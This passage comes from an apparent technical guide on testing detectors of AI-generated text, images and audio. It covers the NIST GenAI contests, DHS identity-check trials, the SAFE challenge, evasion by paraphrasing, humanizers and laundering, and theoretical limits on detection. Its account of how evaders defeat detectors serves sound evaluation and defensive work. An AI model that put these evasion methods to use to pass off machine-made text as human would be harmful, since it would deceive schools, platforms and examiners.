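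Desai and colleagues therefore added their test on 200 recent stories, where accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction. They also collected 1,000 news articles published after the release of every model they tested. They did not know whether people or AI had written these articles, so they treated Pangram 4.1's verdicts as correct. The frontier models agreed with Pangram on 93% to 98% of the articles and flagged as AI between 0.5% and 5% of those that Pangram called human.

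Those figures measure agreement with Pangram, not accuracy. Suppose AI wrote 200 of 1,000 articles, and Pangram catches 140 of them and misses 60 from a new generator. A perfect detector would flag all 200, but it would agree with Pangram on only 94% of the articles and have a measured FPR of 7%, because 60 of the 860 articles that Pangram called human would count as false flags. A detector that missed exactly the same 60 articles would show 100% agreement. Such a test penalises a detector for being more accurate than the one used to label the articles, and it is least reliable for new generators, where the labels are most likely to be wrong.

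Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 0.5% of the 812 articles that Pangram labeled human, or about four articles, compared with 0.01% of the trusted texts. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that these may not be false positives, because newer models could have written some of the articles. One of the researchers works for Pangram's maker, which is another reason not to treat Pangram's labels as ground truth.

A tester can use a second detector to decide which articles to investigate. Articles on which the two detectors disagree are the most informative, and the tester can ask their authors or publishers for drafts and notes. The tester should also check a random sample of the articles on which the detectors agree, because both can miss the same new generator.

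## Running rounds between generator teams and detector teams

A tester working alone has to guess which generators people will use and what they will ask for. In a contest, some teams make those choices and produce the AI-made material, while other teams try to detect it. The organiser scores both sides and repeats the exercise so that each side can respond to what the other has done.

NIST's older contest, the Media Forensics Challenge, scored only detectors. It supported MediFor, a research programme on manipulated media at the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). A team separate from the detector developers made the manipulated images and videos and logged every edit. Testers use the log to tell which items are fake and to work out which kinds of edit a detector misses. NIST later built on this work with OpenMFC, which is free and open to anyone in the world. Teams accept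 a data licence, download the test material, run their own detectors and upload the output, and NIST shows the scores on a leaderboard.

Letting developers download the test items is convenient, but they can then read the items, label them by eye, or adjust a detector until its answers look right. The alternative is a sequestered test set, which developers never see. NIST's first text contest still used downloads, and its problems led to many of the changes NIST made for the 2026 contest.

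### How the 2024 text pilot worked

NIST launched the text contest in April 2024, and Iyer, Seo and colleagues (2025) report the results in *2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)*. For each topic, generator teams received about 25 newswire articles, and their systems had to write a summary of at most 250 words without human help. Detector teams received the summaries without the articles and gave each one a score between 0 and 1. NIST treated every summary as wholly human or wholly AI-made, so the pilot offers no evidence on text that people and AI systems wrote together.

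The rounds fed into each other:

1. NIST had two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, write summaries on ten topics. It mixed these with human summaries and gave them to the detector teams.
2. Generator teams submitted their first entries, on the same ten topics. NIST added these to the first test set, together with more of its own and more human summaries, for the second detector round.
3. Generator teams submitted new entries on all 45 topics, and NIST added those for the third detector round, which ended in January 2025.

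| Detector round | AI-made summaries | Human-made summaries | Detector teams | Detector entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64, all from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 40 | 11 | 50 |
| 2 | 430, including 27 generator entries of ten summaries each | 100 | 8 | 137 |
| 3 | 1,503, including 21 further entries of 45 summaries each | 180 | 6 | 161 |

An entry is one complete set of outputs, and some teams submitted dozens. The last round's 161 detector entries include one that NIST made with a baseline detector.

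Before the detector teams saw a generator entry, NIST's software checked its length and format, screened it for toxic language and ran a baseline detector on it. The generator teams could see the baseline detector's result on a leaderboard, so they knew early how well their text got past a known detector.

Four people wrote summaries for each topic. The articles came from the website of the Document Understanding Conferences, an older series of NIST summarisation contests. If the human summaries came from the same archive, they had been public for years, and a detector could have been trained on them. That training would make its false positive rate (FPR) look lower than it would be on new human writing.

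### Reading the generator-by-detector table

NIST arranged the results in a table with a row for each detector entry and a column for each generator entry. Each cell held the AUC for one pairing. In the third round the table had about 8,000 cells. NIST left a cell blank when the same team had made both the generator and the detector, since that team knew what to look for.

A row of high values means that a detector catches most generators, and a column of low values means that a generator gets past most detectors. Iyer and colleagues found a few of each in the third round, which an average over the whole table would have hidden.

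AUC ignores whether a detector's scores make sense as probabilities, so NIST also reported the Brier score, the average squared gap between score and truth, separately for AI-made and human-made items. NIST treats a Brier score above 0.25 on human items as poor calibration, since always answering 0.5 would score 0.25. Separate scores matter because 89% of the third test set was AI-made. A program that always answered "certainly AI" would get a seemingly good Brier score of 0.107 over all the items, but a perfect 0 on the AI-made summaries and the worst possible 1 on the human-made ones.

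These pairings from the third round show how differently one detector can do against different generators:

| Detector entry | Generator entry | AUC | Brier score, AI-made | Brier score, human-made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 409 | 189 | 0.997 | 0.011 | 0.006 |
| 397 | 193 | 0.997 | 0.000 | 0.006 |
| 397 | 111 | 0.497 | 1.000 | 0.006 |
| 417 | 114 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.009 |
| 417 | 67 | 0.401 | 0.994 | 0.009 |

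(In the published list of successful pairings, the columns holding the two entry numbers are swapped. The table above corrects this.)

The figures for detector 397 fit a program that answers only 0 or 1. Its reported Brier score on the human summaries is 0.0056, or 1/180, which is what it would get if it scored one of them 1 and the rest 0. NIST reports an AUC of 0.9972 for entry 193. This fits if all of that entry's AI-made summaries scored 1, since they would outscore 179 human summaries and tie with one, and a tie counts as half. The reported AUC for entry 111 is 0.4972, which fits if all of its summaries scored 0, tying with 179 human summaries and losing to one.

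Detector 397 almost certainly had an FPR of 0.6% and a true positive rate (TPR) of 100% against entry 193 and 0% against entry 111, although both entries came from the same generator team. It also caught six other generator entries completely and missed three others completely. A test on entry 193 alone would have given a buyer no warning of these misses.

The scores in individual cells are reported to four decimal places but are less precise than that. With ten AI-made and 100 human-made summaries, as in the second round, an AUC of 0.80 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.63 to 0.97, even if all the summaries are independent. A detector that guesses at random would, 95% of the time, score between about 0.31 and 0.69. Entries with 45 summaries are more precise, and the interval around 0.80 is about 0.72 to 0.88.

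The evidence on false positives is even more limited. Detector 397 flagged one of 180 human summaries, which puts the 95% upper bound on its FPR at 2.6%. Even a detector that flagged none would have an upper bound of 1.7%. These bounds assume that the summaries are independent, but the four on each topic probably aren't, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. NIST's leaderboard reported the TPR at an FPR of 10%, which 180 summaries are enough to estimate, but few schools would tolerate that many false accusations.

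It is also unclear what the successful generators achieved. Iyer and colleagues list about a dozen measures of summary quality but give no quality results for the entries. A system that copied sentences from the human-written articles might often evade detectors that never saw those articles, but that would be weak evidence that its own writing is human-like.

### Whether the detectors improved

Iyer and colleagues plotted the AUCs of all detector entries by round. The share of AUCs near 1 rose with each of the three rounds. They take this as a sign that detectors generally improved, but note that the rounds used different test sets. Some of the improvement is probably real, but the plot does not show how much.

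Because the plot counts entries rather than teams, the share of high-scoring entries can rise even if no detector improves. A single team made 8 of the 50 entries in the first round, 47 of 137 in the second and 92 of 161 in the third. Suppose team A's detector has an AUC of 0.95 and team B's has an AUC of 0.60. If each team submits one entry in the first round, half the entries are above 0.9. If team A then submits nine near-identical entries in the next round and team B submits one, 90% are above 0.9, although neither detector has changed. Giving each team equal weight would avoid this.

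Five of the eleven detector teams also dropped out. If the weak ones left, the average would rise even if no detector improved. The teams that left had mixed first-round results. One had an entry with an AUC of 0.48 against GPT-4, and another had one with an AUC of 0.985.

The material also changed. In the third round, 63% of the AI-made summaries came from the second batch of generator entries, which only three teams submitted. These entries may have been easier to detect than the first batch. Detector 409, the strongest in NIST's list, was near-perfect against 14 of the 21 entries in the second batch and 11 of the 27 in the first. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if generators got harder to detect with each round.

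Finally, the test sets overlapped. The second contained all of the first, and the third contained the 270 summaries that generator teams had made for the second. Detector teams had therefore held some of the items for months and received scores on them. In principle, a team could use those scores to work out the labels. If it rated one summary as more likely to be AI-made than all the others and resubmitted, the change in its AUC would show whether that summary was AI-made. Nothing in the results suggests that a team did this deliberately, but a team that submits 92 entries and keeps what works is also learning from the test labels, to a lesser degree.

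Following a single team across rounds gives better evidence. The detector 409 team submitted one entry in each round. Against GPT-4, its AUC rose from 0.938 in the first round to 0.997 in the third, and its Brier score on human summaries fell from 0.074 to 0.006. GPT-4 was in both rounds, so a change of generator does not explain the gain, though the third round covered 45 topics instead of ten, some of them familiar. Another team's results got worse. One of its first-round entries had an AUC of 0.996 against GPT-3.5 and 1.000 against GPT-4, but in the third round five of its seven entries gave scores near zero to all the summaries from at least one generator entry.

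To separate better detectors from easier generators, an organiser has to run old and new versions of both against each other. An invented example:

| | Older generator | Newer generator |
|---|---|---|
| Older detector | AUC 0.90 | AUC 0.75 |
| Newer detector | AUC 0.95 | AUC 0.88 |

The newer detector is better against both generators, and the newer generator is harder for both detectors. An organiser who compares only the two rounds as they happened would miss this and conclude from the scores of 0.90 and then 0.88 that detection got slightly worse. In the pilot, NIST could fill three of these cells because later test sets included earlier generator entries. It could not fill the top-right cell because teams uploaded scores and kept their programs, so NIST had no first-round detector to run on third-round text. Scoring a set of unchanged items separately in every round would also have helped,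 and the overlap between the test sets came close to providing such a set.

### Sealed detectors and a blind test set

For its 2026 text challenge, NIST (2026) plans to have generator and detector teams submit the programs themselves as Docker images, files that contain a program and everything it needs to run. NIST would then run each image on its own servers as a container, an isolated process, against a test set that no participant sees and that NIST may never release.

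The technical rules close off most of the routes by which a developer could adapt to the test:

- Teams must finish all training and tuning before they submit.
- The container has no network access, so it cannot send test items out or fetch help. The only exception is for approved systems that need a large general-purpose model, which they reach through connections that NIST controls.
- The input folder is read-only, and the system can write only to one output folder.
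- Identical inputs must produce identical outputs, so that others can reproduce a score.
- NIST sets a maximum number of submissions.

An organiser who keeps the sealed containers can also run those frozen detectors on next year's generators, which would fill the missing cell in the table above. NIST does not mention this advantage.

When participants submit their systems and get back only scores, they can't see which items their systems got wrong, so they learn less from taking part. A company that sells its detector as a web service would have to hand over the whole program, and some companies will probably refuse. Capping submissions reduces the information that leaks through scores but doesn't eliminate it.

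*Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* describes a contest to detect deepfakes in images degraded in common and uncommon ways, with 337 participants and 57 final submissions. Teams ran their own detectors but had only 24 hours with the unlabelled test material. The organisers then scored the top solutions again on a private test set, to catch any that had adapted to the first one. This approach takes less work than running every team's software, and it concentrates the extra checking on the top solutions, where cheating or luck would matter most.

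NIST also added a third kind of team, prompters, who write two sets of instructions for the submitted generators. One set should produce accurate text, and the other should produce misleading text that the public would believe. Detectors have to estimate both the likelihood that a text is AI-made and the share of people who would believe its main message. NIST says it wants the misleading texts as training data for detectors that recognise such narratives. Predicting belief is a different task from identifying AI authorship, and a detector can do well on one and badly on the other.

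#### Why a generator should aim for an AUC of 0.5

In the pilot, a generator could succeed by reducing detectors to guessing, with an AUC of about 0.5, or by pushing their AUC below 0.5, so that its text scored as more human than human writing. NIST considered the second outcome relevant to national security because an adversary might use such a generator.

In its 2026 plan, NIST favours an AUC near 0.5. It argues that a lower AUC, which means the detector was fooled more thoroughly, is a sign of "over-deception" rather than of text that resembles human writing.

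In the pilot, detector 474 had an AUC of 0.008 on generator entry 95, so the human summary got the higher score in more than 99% of pairs. Reversing the detector's scores would give an AUC of 0.992. The summaries in entry 95 were therefore very easy to tell from human ones, and the detector had only learned the difference the wrong way round. If a generator's text really resembles human writing, the AUC is 0.5, and reversing the scores doesn't change it.

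Someone who wants to get a text past one particular detector today is happy with an AUC of 0.008, though that success lasts only until the developer notices and retrains. Before the first round, an organiser should choose whether the contest measures how human the text is or how exposed the current detectors are, because that determines whether generator teams should aim for an AUC near 0.5 or near 0.

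Averaging can also be misleading under the new target. NIST intends to average a prompter's AUC over all its prompts. If half of the prompts give an AUC of 0.1 and the other half 0.9, the average is 0.5, even though all the texts are easy to tell from human writing. Averaging each AUC's distance from 0.5 would give 0.4 here, and 0 if detectors could only guess on every prompt.

NIST also hasn't settled on one rule everywhere. On its *GenAI* page for the 2026 text challenge, a generator still succeeds if the AUC is 0.5 or less or the Brier score is 0.25 or more. NIST called the plan preliminary and said it would adjust the plan after talks with registered teams, so entrants need to check which version applies to them.

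There are no results yet. NIST planned to start the first phase on 27 July 2026 and end the second on 30 October. It has since moved the dry run to September and October and no longer gives dates for either phase. In late October, NIST still listed the dry-run submissions and the planned image and audio contests as coming soon. The sealed design is sound, but until the first phase ends there will be no evidence of how many teams will accept its conditions.

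### NIST's deepfake tests for forensic examiners

A contest ranks systems, but a forensic examiner has to defend one tool's verdict on one item, possibly in court. *Guardians of Forensic Evidence*, a NIST project description updated in August 2026, proposes training examiners to validate software themselves. The US government's AI Action Plan recommends that NIST consider turning the project into a formal guideline and a voluntary benchmark.

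The examiner begins with a specific question, such as whether an image is authentic, whether someone has swapped a face, or which part of a picture was altered. The examiner then collects reference items that resemble real casework, including low-quality surveillance footage and files compressed by social media platforms. The detectors are trained on older fakes, and the examiner tests them on both older and newer ones. The examiner repeats the test when new generators appear and after every software update, because an update that improves detection of new fakes can make a tool worse on old ones.

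NIST is preparing a Challenge Kit with a sample dataset, scoring software and a technical guide, which it presents as training material for agencies learning to build their own test sets.

That is a sensible division of labour, since a police laboratory knows what its evidence looks like and NIST does not. But one laboratory's test set will be small. If an examiner tests a tool on 50 genuine photographs and it flags none, the upper 95% bound on the FPR is 5.8%. Agencies would have to pool their sets to get a much lower bound. NIST's guidance relies on the ROC curve and AUC, so an examiner who testifies in court should also report the FPR at the threshold used, with its upper bound.

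Training detectors on older generators and testing them on newer ones is another use of the date split, and an early trial showed why each detector needs its own test. In a NIST talk also called *Guardians of Forensic Evidence*, Guan, Zhang and Horan (2024) described two image detectors trained on fakes from older generators. They tested both on one dataset from familiar generators and two from newer ones. One detector struggled with the newer fakes and the other handled them well. Two detectors are far too few to show how common either outcome is, but they do show that the age of the training data does not by itself predict the result.

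A separate NIST project, GenAI Deepfakes 2026, builds harder test images. According to NIST's *GenAI* page for the project, it starts with AI-made faces that belong to no real person, which avoids using anyone's likeness. NIST then swaps faces, bodies and backgrounds, alters the images to mislead detectors while keeping them realistic to human viewers, and checks the result with face verification systems. If the unaltered reference images are AI-made, a detector that flags them is right, so they cannot be used to measure false positives. The benchmark needs genuine photographs for that.

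NIST justifies the project by citing a 45% to 50% drop in performance between academic tests and real use. That range matches the AUC drops Chandra and colleagues reported for Deepfake-Eval-2024, where newer generators were only one of several causes.

### Identity checks at the Department of Homeland Security

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tests products that verify people's identity when they open a bank account or apply for a benefit online. The applicant photographs an identity document and takes a selfie, and software checks whether the document is genuine, whether the two faces match, and whether a live person is in front of the camera. DHS runs the test series, called the Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR), at the Maryland Test Facility, a laboratory that handles the products and the test material itself.

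In 2025 RIVR tested the three functions in turn, according to Biometric Update's *Remote Identity Validation Rally enters biometric PAD phase*. PAD, or presentation attack detection, is spotting someone who holds up a photograph, a mask or a screen in place of their own face. Most products matched selfies to documents well. According to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*, spoof detection was far worse than matching and varied widely between products.

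Checking the documents was the weakest function. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that none of the seven systems DHS tested was robust. One met the target for false acceptance and another met the target for false rejection. A system that meets only one of these targets may simply have an extreme threshold.

The term "false acceptance rate" can confuse a reader who moves between the two agencies' work. In identity checking, it is the share of fraudulent documents that the system lets through, or 100% minus the TPR. The false rejection rate is the share of genuine documents that the system refuses, which is the FPR. Iyer and colleagues, at NIST, however, give "false acceptance rate" as another name for the FPR.

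*DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs* (Kimery, 2026) reported in September that DHS was extending the tests to deepfakes and AI-generated identity documents. In October, *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing* (Singal, 2026) gave the benchmarks for the second series, RIVR-2, which cover deepfake detection alongside the older functions. DHS plans harder datasets, recurring tests and, for a third series, results that name the vendors.

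Results would be more informative if they were published with vendors' names. DHS reported the 2025 document results without names, and vendors who had done well identified themselves. One of these, Identy.io, announced that its spoof detector had let through 0% of attacks, the best result among 18 products, according to Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*. Vendors with poor results had no reason to come forward, so a buyer who collected the public claims would find mostly successes. Even the 0% is hard to interpret without knowing how many attacks were tried, and it covers only the kinds of attack that the laboratory used.

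### What volunteer contests leave out

Participation in these contests is voluntary. For the 2024 pilot, 172 people or organisations registered, and teams from 14 organisations took part. NIST identified the teams only by codes, so a school cannot look up the results for a product it is considering. For 2026, NIST plans to publish team names but forbids participants to advertise their standing. A vendor with a weak product has little to gain from entering, so the average contest entry may be better than the average product. It could also be worse, if the strongest companies see no need for a NIST score. The contest results don't show which is true.

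The winning detector's score also tends to overstate its performance. If 161 detectors all had a true AUC of 0.80 against a generator entry with 45 summaries, and their errors were independent, random variation alone would give the best of them about 0.91. Variants of one team's detector make similar errors, so the real inflation in the pilot was probably smaller. Still, the top detector on a crowded leaderboard will probably do somewhat worse next time. Scoring the leaders again on new material, as the NTIRE organisers did, corrects for this.

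The pilot used only news summaries of up to 250 words, so its best results are no evidence about how detectors perform on student essays or product reviews. Its share of AI text was also artificially high. For a detector with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%, about 1% of flags would have been wrong in the contest, compared with 68% in a class where 5% of essays are AI-made.

Generator teams are also a poor stand-in for people who evade detection. Teams in the pilot tried to fool all the detectors at once and saw their results only after submitting. A student who subscribes to the detector their university uses can check a draft, change a paragraph and check again, as often as they like. Few contest rounds test a single detector this hard, so measuring how well it withstands such attempts requires a test that lets attackers check and revise just as freely.

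## Testing AI-output detectors against deliberate evasion

A claim that a detector is "robust to evasion" means little unless the tester specifies what the evader knows about the detector, how many attempts they get at each item, and how much damage to the item they will accept. The tester should set these limits before the test and publish them with the results.

### Describing the evader

Different people have very different access to a detector, and the tester should copy the access that the likely evaders have:

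| What the evader knows | Who is in this position | What the tester gives the evader |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the detector | Someone who runs a text through a rewriting tool once and submits it | No access |
| The verdict | Someone whose posts a platform either removes or leaves up | "Flagged" or "not flagged" for each attempt |
| The score | A student who subscribes to the detector that the university uses | The number for each attempt |
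| The model itself | Anyone, if the developer has published the detector | A full copy |

Early evidence from image detection suggests that keeping a detector's model secret gives limited protection against evasion. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes an experiment in which Carlini and Farid cut a detector's AUC from 0.95 to 0.22 with changes that people cannot see. They had no access to the detector and worked against a substitute. In tests for *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for image detectors, images altered to fool one detector tended to fool others with a similar design.

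Testing a detector only against weak evaders is acceptable if the developer states that limit openly. *Ghosts Beneath Textures* (2026) limits its robustness claims for a new image detector to evaders without access to the model, and explicitly excludes alterations optimised against the detector itself.

The number of attempts matters because the evader submits only the best one. Suppose each rewrite of a text has a 10% chance of getting past a detector. If the attempts were independent, ten of them would give a 65% chance that at least one succeeds, and the TPR would fall from 90% to 35%. Real attempts on the same text are not independent, so the loss is usually smaller. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) measured this loss for the larger of OpenAI's GPT-2 detectors. At an FPR of 1%, the detector caught 100% of the untouched AI passages and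 about 92% after one automatic rewrite. When the evader could make ten rewrites and keep the one with the lowest detector score, the detector caught 80%. It would have caught about 43% if the ten attempts had been independent.

The remaining limit is quality, since an altered item is useful to the evader only if it still does its job. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) checked whether 11 commercial humanizers changed numbers, names and quoted phrases. Of the 20 source texts that contained such details, each humanizer changed or dropped at least one detail in 35% to 65%, depending on the tool. Many of the quoted phrases were sample wordings, not reported speech, so rewording them did little harm. Counting only numbers and names, the range was 11% to 58%. A program did the checking, and AI systems, not people, judged the program's accuracy.

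A tester can account for errors that evasion introduces into the text. Suppose an evader gets 60 of 100 AI-written reports past a detector, but introduces a wrong figure into 25 of those 60. The detector's true positive rate (TPR) is 40%, and only 35 reports got through intact. Both numbers are worth publishing, because a spammer may not care about wrong figures but a student probably does.

Wang and colleagues found no reliable relationship between how well a tool evaded detectors and how much it damaged the text. Across the 11 tools, the rank correlation between keeping details and evading detectors was −0.46, with a 95% interval from −0.65 to 0.08. The two tools that evaded detectors least still altered details in 55% and 45% of the texts. The tester therefore has to check quality separately for each method.

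### Plotting detection against effort

One robustness figure hides how quickly detection falls as the evader works harder. It is better to report the TPR at a fixed FPR for each level of effort. Sadasivan and colleagues provide the data for such a curve. They had a Llama 2 model write passages and a smaller model rewrite them up to five times in succession. The table gives the TPR at an FPR of 1% for a detector based on how probable a language model finds the words, for OpenAI's trained classifier, and for a watermark:

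| Rounds of rewriting | Word-probability detector | Trained classifier | Watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 65% | 99% |
| 1 | 65% | 60% | 53% |
| 2 | 54% | 56% | 36% |
| 3 | 52% | 56% | 32% |
| 4 | 49% | 50% | 29% |
| 5 | 48% | 52% | 26% |

On untouched text, the word-probability detector looks far better than the trained classifier, but after two rounds of rewriting it is slightly worse. Most of the decline for the word-probability detector and the watermark comes in those first two rounds, which even someone making little effort might complete. Later rounds help the evader little and reduce the text's quality somewhat. When the same model rewrote another generator's text, human raters judged that 92% of passages kept all or most of their meaning after one round, and 80% after five. Because the generators are old, the table is useful for its method but not as a guide to current detectors.

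Effort can also be measured in attempts, minutes or money. The unit should suit the evader, and the curve should extend at least to the effort a motivated person would make.

The tester sets the detector's threshold on unaltered human-made items before the evasion starts, then keeps it fixed. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) rewrote AI text with a model from 2023 and tested nine detectors. At the threshold for a 1% FPR, all nine caught less of the AI text after rewriting, yet AUC rose for five of them, as if the text had become easier to detect. Binoculars' AUC rose from 0.854 to 0.935 while its TPR fell from 74% to 68%.

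They also departed from the usual design by altering the human-written texts in the same way as the AI-written ones. Other testers should do the same, because people edit their work too and software can leave invisible traces in a document. One alteration invisible to readers raised the AUC of a simple word-probability detector from 0.752 to 0.996 when only the AI texts had it. When the human texts had it as well, the AUC was 0.576. At the threshold that flagged 1% of unaltered human texts, the detector flagged 98% of altered human texts. In a second collection, two detectors flagged all 1,440 altered human texts.

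Cleaning the text before scoring it brought that false positive rate back down to 1%. Cleaning could not undo changes to the wording, so a developer who adds this step still needs to test the detector on reworded text.

### Why a fixed list of old tricks is too easy

Many robustness benchmarks apply a standard list of known alterations, and developers can train on the same list. A detector that passes has therefore shown that it can handle known evasion methods, but it may still fail against new ones.

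*Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* (Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews, 2025) presents a detector that compares a text's writing style with 100 unaltered examples from the generator. Across a range of existing evasion methods, it had an average AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.66 and 0.70 for two well-known detectors that had no such examples. It had an AUC of 0.96 even against generators that the researchers had trained, using a standard method, to fool it. A developer could reasonably have called the detector robust based on these results alone.

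The researchers then built a new rewriting system with this detector's strengths in mind. It evaded all the detectors, including the style-based one, when they were given only one document at a time. Passing an adaptive test therefore shows only that particular people, with a stated amount of access and effort, failed to evade the detector. A report should say who the evaders were and how long they worked.

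Results on commercial rewriting tools also go out of date. Pangram stayed accurate on humanized text in Jabarian and Imas's 2025 study. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* tested AI-rewritten scientific abstracts from 2023 to 2025 before and after running them through one commercial humanizer. Humanizing raised Pangram's miss rate at a threshold of 0.5 from 13.5% to 96.6%, and GPTZero's from 38.4% to 96.1%. The two studies used different texts, humanizers and detector versions, so the comparison does not show which of these caused the difference. The second study also did not check whether the humanized abstracts still reported the science correctly, so it is unclear how much of this evasion would remain if the rewrites had to meet a quality standard.

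Detection also depends on the text the evader starts from. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, compared matched versions of the same items at an FPR of 1%. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars caught 91% and 94% of unedited generator text, and 78% and 83% after the same generator had rewritten its own text. When a generator rewrote text by a person, they caught only 31% and 15%. If a test pools the two kinds of rewriting, its detection rate will depend mostly on the proportion of each, so rewritten human text needs its own group here too.

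### The SAFE challenge: untouched, processed and laundered speech

The Synthetic Audio Forensics Evaluation (SAFE) challenge shows how to grade a test by difficulty. Trapeznikov, Cummer and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Audio Forensics Evaluation (SAFE) Challenge*, describe how the organisers presented fake speech from the same 13 generators in three stages. (The paper's abstract gives 17 generators, but the paper lists 13.)

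| Stage | Fake clips | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 2,600 | None |
| Processed | 4,940 | 18 kinds of processing, mostly common ones such as compression and resampling, plus untouched copies |
| Laundered | 2,600 | Four methods of hiding that a clip is synthetic |

Every stage used the same 4,200 clips of real speech, 200 from each of 21 sources, including podcasts, phone calls, old radio broadcasts and audiobooks, in several languages. The organisers chose the laundering methods that most reduced detection by their own baseline detectors.

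Teams uploaded their detectors, and the organisers ran them without internet access, so no team saw a clip. Each detector had to answer "real" or "generated", which forced every team to commit to a threshold in advance. Twelve teams made more than 700 submissions in the first round, which lasted 70 days. These are the results of the five best, ranked by their results on untouched speech. Each cell gives the TPR, the FPR and, in brackets, the margin over chance in percentage points:

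| Team | Untouched | Processed | Laundered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politecnico di Milano | 79%, 5% (74) | 67%, 7% (60) | 39%, 8% (31) |
| Purdue University | 74%, 20% (54) | 44%, 10% (34) | 60%, 50% (10) |
| University of Chinese Academy of Sciences | 77%, 29% (48) | 84%, 29% (55) | 41%, 28% (13) |
| Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology | 46%, 10% (36) | 67%, 23% (44) | 55%, 24% (31) |
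| Hangzhou Dianzi University | 86%, 51% (35) | 92%, 77% (15) | 81%, 79% (2) |

The Milan team's detector caught half as many laundered fakes as untouched ones, while its false positive rate rose only from 5% to 8%. Hangzhou's detector caught 81% of the laundered fakes but also flagged 79% of the real clips as fake.

Purdue's false positive rate went from 20% to 10% to 50% on the same real clips, so the team must have entered different detectors or thresholds at different stages. To compare the stages cleanly, an organiser should run one frozen detector with one threshold through all of them.

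Ordinary processing did not always make fakes harder to detect. Two teams had a larger margin on processed speech than on untouched speech. Trapeznikov and colleagues suggest that some processing made the fakes resemble the output of generators that the detectors had been trained on.

The false flags were also spread very unevenly across sources. The Milan detector's overall FPR on untouched speech was 5%, but its published accuracy for each source implies that it flagged about 55% of the clips in a collection of Arabic speech. That collection, one of 21 sources, accounts for more than half of the detector's false flags.

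No laundering method was the hardest for every detector. The Milan detector did worst on a combination of methods, but Purdue's detector did better on that combination than on any method alone. A tester should therefore report each detector's worst result as well as its average.

SAFE is limited as a test of evasion because its organisers altered only the fake clips, so it doesn't measure the false positive rate on real recordings with the same alterations. Shill and Nandi's results for text suggest that this rate could be much higher than the rate on unaltered recordings.

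The organisers also chose the laundering methods from their own baselines and did not adapt them to the teams' detectors. The detector teams could submit five times a day and see their accuracy on 10 of the real sources and 7 of the generators, and those clips also counted towards the final ranking. The Milan team's balanced accuracy on untouched speech rose from 0.52 in its first submission to 0.87 in its last, and no team started above 0.65. Outside a contest, the evader is usually the one who can keep trying, so a TPR of 39% on laundered speech is probably optimistic for a detector facing a determined evader.

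The organisers' later video contest showed a similar pattern. According to *Advancing Reliable Synthetic Video Detection* (2026), detection was strong on unmodified fakes, but every team did worse after processing. The best teams did well on fakes from generators absent from their training data, so processing seems to have been a bigger problem in that contest than new generators.

### How good any detector could be

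Some limits on detection do not depend on how a detector works. Human writers and a generator each produce any given text with some probability. The total variation distance (TV) between these two sources is the largest difference, across all possible groups of texts, in their probabilities of producing a text from the same group. It is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if no text could come from both.

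The texts a detector flags are one such group. The TPR is the probability that an AI-generated text falls into the group, and the FPR is the probability that a human-written one does. The margin over chance, TPR minus FPR, therefore cannot exceed TV.

Sadasivan and colleagues used this to limit the AUC. Since the TPR can be at most FPR + TV, and never more than 1, the ROC curve must stay below a line that starts at height TV on the left edge and rises at 45 degrees until it reaches 1. The area above that line is a triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV, so its area is (1 − TV)²/2. Subtracting it from 1 gives

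AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

If the total variation distance between human and AI text is 0.2, a detector's AUC is at most 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68, and its true positive rate is at most 21% at a false positive rate of 1%.

| TV | Highest possible AUC | Highest possible TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.89 | 0.994 | 90% |

As the last row shows, a detector can catch 90% of AI text at an FPR of 1% only if the two sources are almost completely different.

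#### Several texts from one source

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that a detector often has more than one text to work with. Someone checking whether a social media account is a bot, for example, can collect many of its posts. If the posts are independent, the TV between collections approaches 1 as the collections grow, as long as the TV for a single post is above zero. The number of texts needed for a given AUC grows roughly with 1/TV², so halving the TV quadruples the number needed.

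Suppose AI and human posts differ only in their use of one phrase, which appears in 60% of AI posts and 40% of human posts, for a total variation distance (TV) of 0.2. Flagging every post that contains the phrase would catch 60% of AI posts but also flag 40% of human posts, which is too inaccurate to be useful. But if a platform has 100 posts from each account and flags accounts that use the phrase in at least 52 of them, it catches about 96% of the AI accounts and flags about 1% of the human ones.

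In an experiment with real text, Chakraborty and colleagues raised a simple detector's AUC from 0.73 to 0.97 by giving it two texts from the same source instead of one. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, a second independent text would raise the AUC only to about 0.81, so something besides the extra evidence may have helped.

Schnell (2026) points out in *Who Wrote This?* that the two results are compatible. Sadasivan and colleagues describe what happens when the sources move closer together, while Chakraborty and colleagues describe how more evidence can help detect the difference that remains. Experiments by Rivera Soto and colleagues fit both accounts. Their rewriting system defeated detectors given one document, but detection recovered as the number of documents grew.

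The reply helps a platform more than a teacher, who often has only one essay to judge. It also assumes that one person's posts are like random draws from all human writing. In the invented example, a person who uses the phrase in 55% of their posts would be flagged about three times in four, and collecting more posts would make the mistake more likely.

#### What the theorem leaves open

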